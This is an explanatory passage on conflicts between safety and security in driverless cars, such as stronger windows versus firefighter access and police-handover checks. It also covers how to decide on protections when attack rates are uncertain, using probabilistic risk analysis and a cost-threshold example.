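Two reasonable constraints can conflict, as they did in the attack on Sherman Watson. According to the AI Incident Database, the car stayed still after a man grabbed its bumper, which kept the man from being dragged but left Watson within reach of both attackers. The Autopian argues that a driverless car could deal with hostile people only by behaving in ways that could be dangerous.

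A company can also protect passengers without changing how the car moves. Stronger windows give the police more time to arrive and do not endanger anyone outside, but they make it harder for firefighters to break in, so the company should test them with a rescue crew. A loud outside speaker may attract help, and faster support lets passengers know what is happening. The safety case can then give priority to the rule against moving and state what risk remains for passengers.

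Security and safety can also conflict in less visible ways. Checking that a police officer is genuine before handing over the controls keeps thieves out, but delays officers who need to clear the road. Releasing a security fix quickly leaves less time to check that the car still brakes properly. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), published by the UK government, warns that unmanaged conflicts between security, safety and users' needs can create new ways for a system to fail.

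*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes how Pereira and colleagues combined STPA with a US government guide to threats and vulnerabilities to automatically detect conflicts between pairs of safety and security constraints. Finding a conflict early is useful, but people still have to decide which constraint takes priority.

### Deciding without a reliable rate

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend the use of probabilities in terrorism assessments, even if nobody can predict an adversary. Governments and companies have limited money and must decide what to protect, so they make assumptions about the likelihood of an attack even if they refuse to write them down. Brown and Cox later replied to the paper.

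Describing probabilities in words instead of numbers can hide large disagreements. In 1951, US intelligence officials described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". One of them had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, while the State Department had assumed much lower odds. The officials who had agreed on the wording had meant odds ranging from 20–80 to 80–20. A safety case that rates an attack as "low" or "medium" could cause the same confusion.

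Ezell and colleagues accept that adversaries adapt. They recommend estimating the chance of an attack under the present defences, then reassessing it each time the defences change. Because nobody can be sure that the adversary has noticed a change, they suggest showing decision-makers both estimates. They also note that experts find it easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely than to assign an exact probability to either.

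A record of few past attacks may show that the protection works, even if many people want to attack. *Application of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* attributes the low chance of an attack on US nuclear sites to their protection, not to a lack of interest among adversaries. A delivery company that removed the alarms from its robots because thefts were rare could find that the alarms had been preventing them.

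Often a company needs to know only whether the number of attacks is above or below a certain level. Suppose stronger windows would cost a fleet $2 million a year. If an attack on an occupied car causes $50,000 of harm on average, and the windows would prevent half of it, they pay for themselves at 80 attacks a year. Managers who expect between 100 and 400 attacks a year can decide to buy the windows without a better estimate. If their range is 10 to 400, they should find out more or consider how much harm they could accept in a bad year. Once the windows are in place, attackers may turn to the tyres, and the managers would then need a new estimate.
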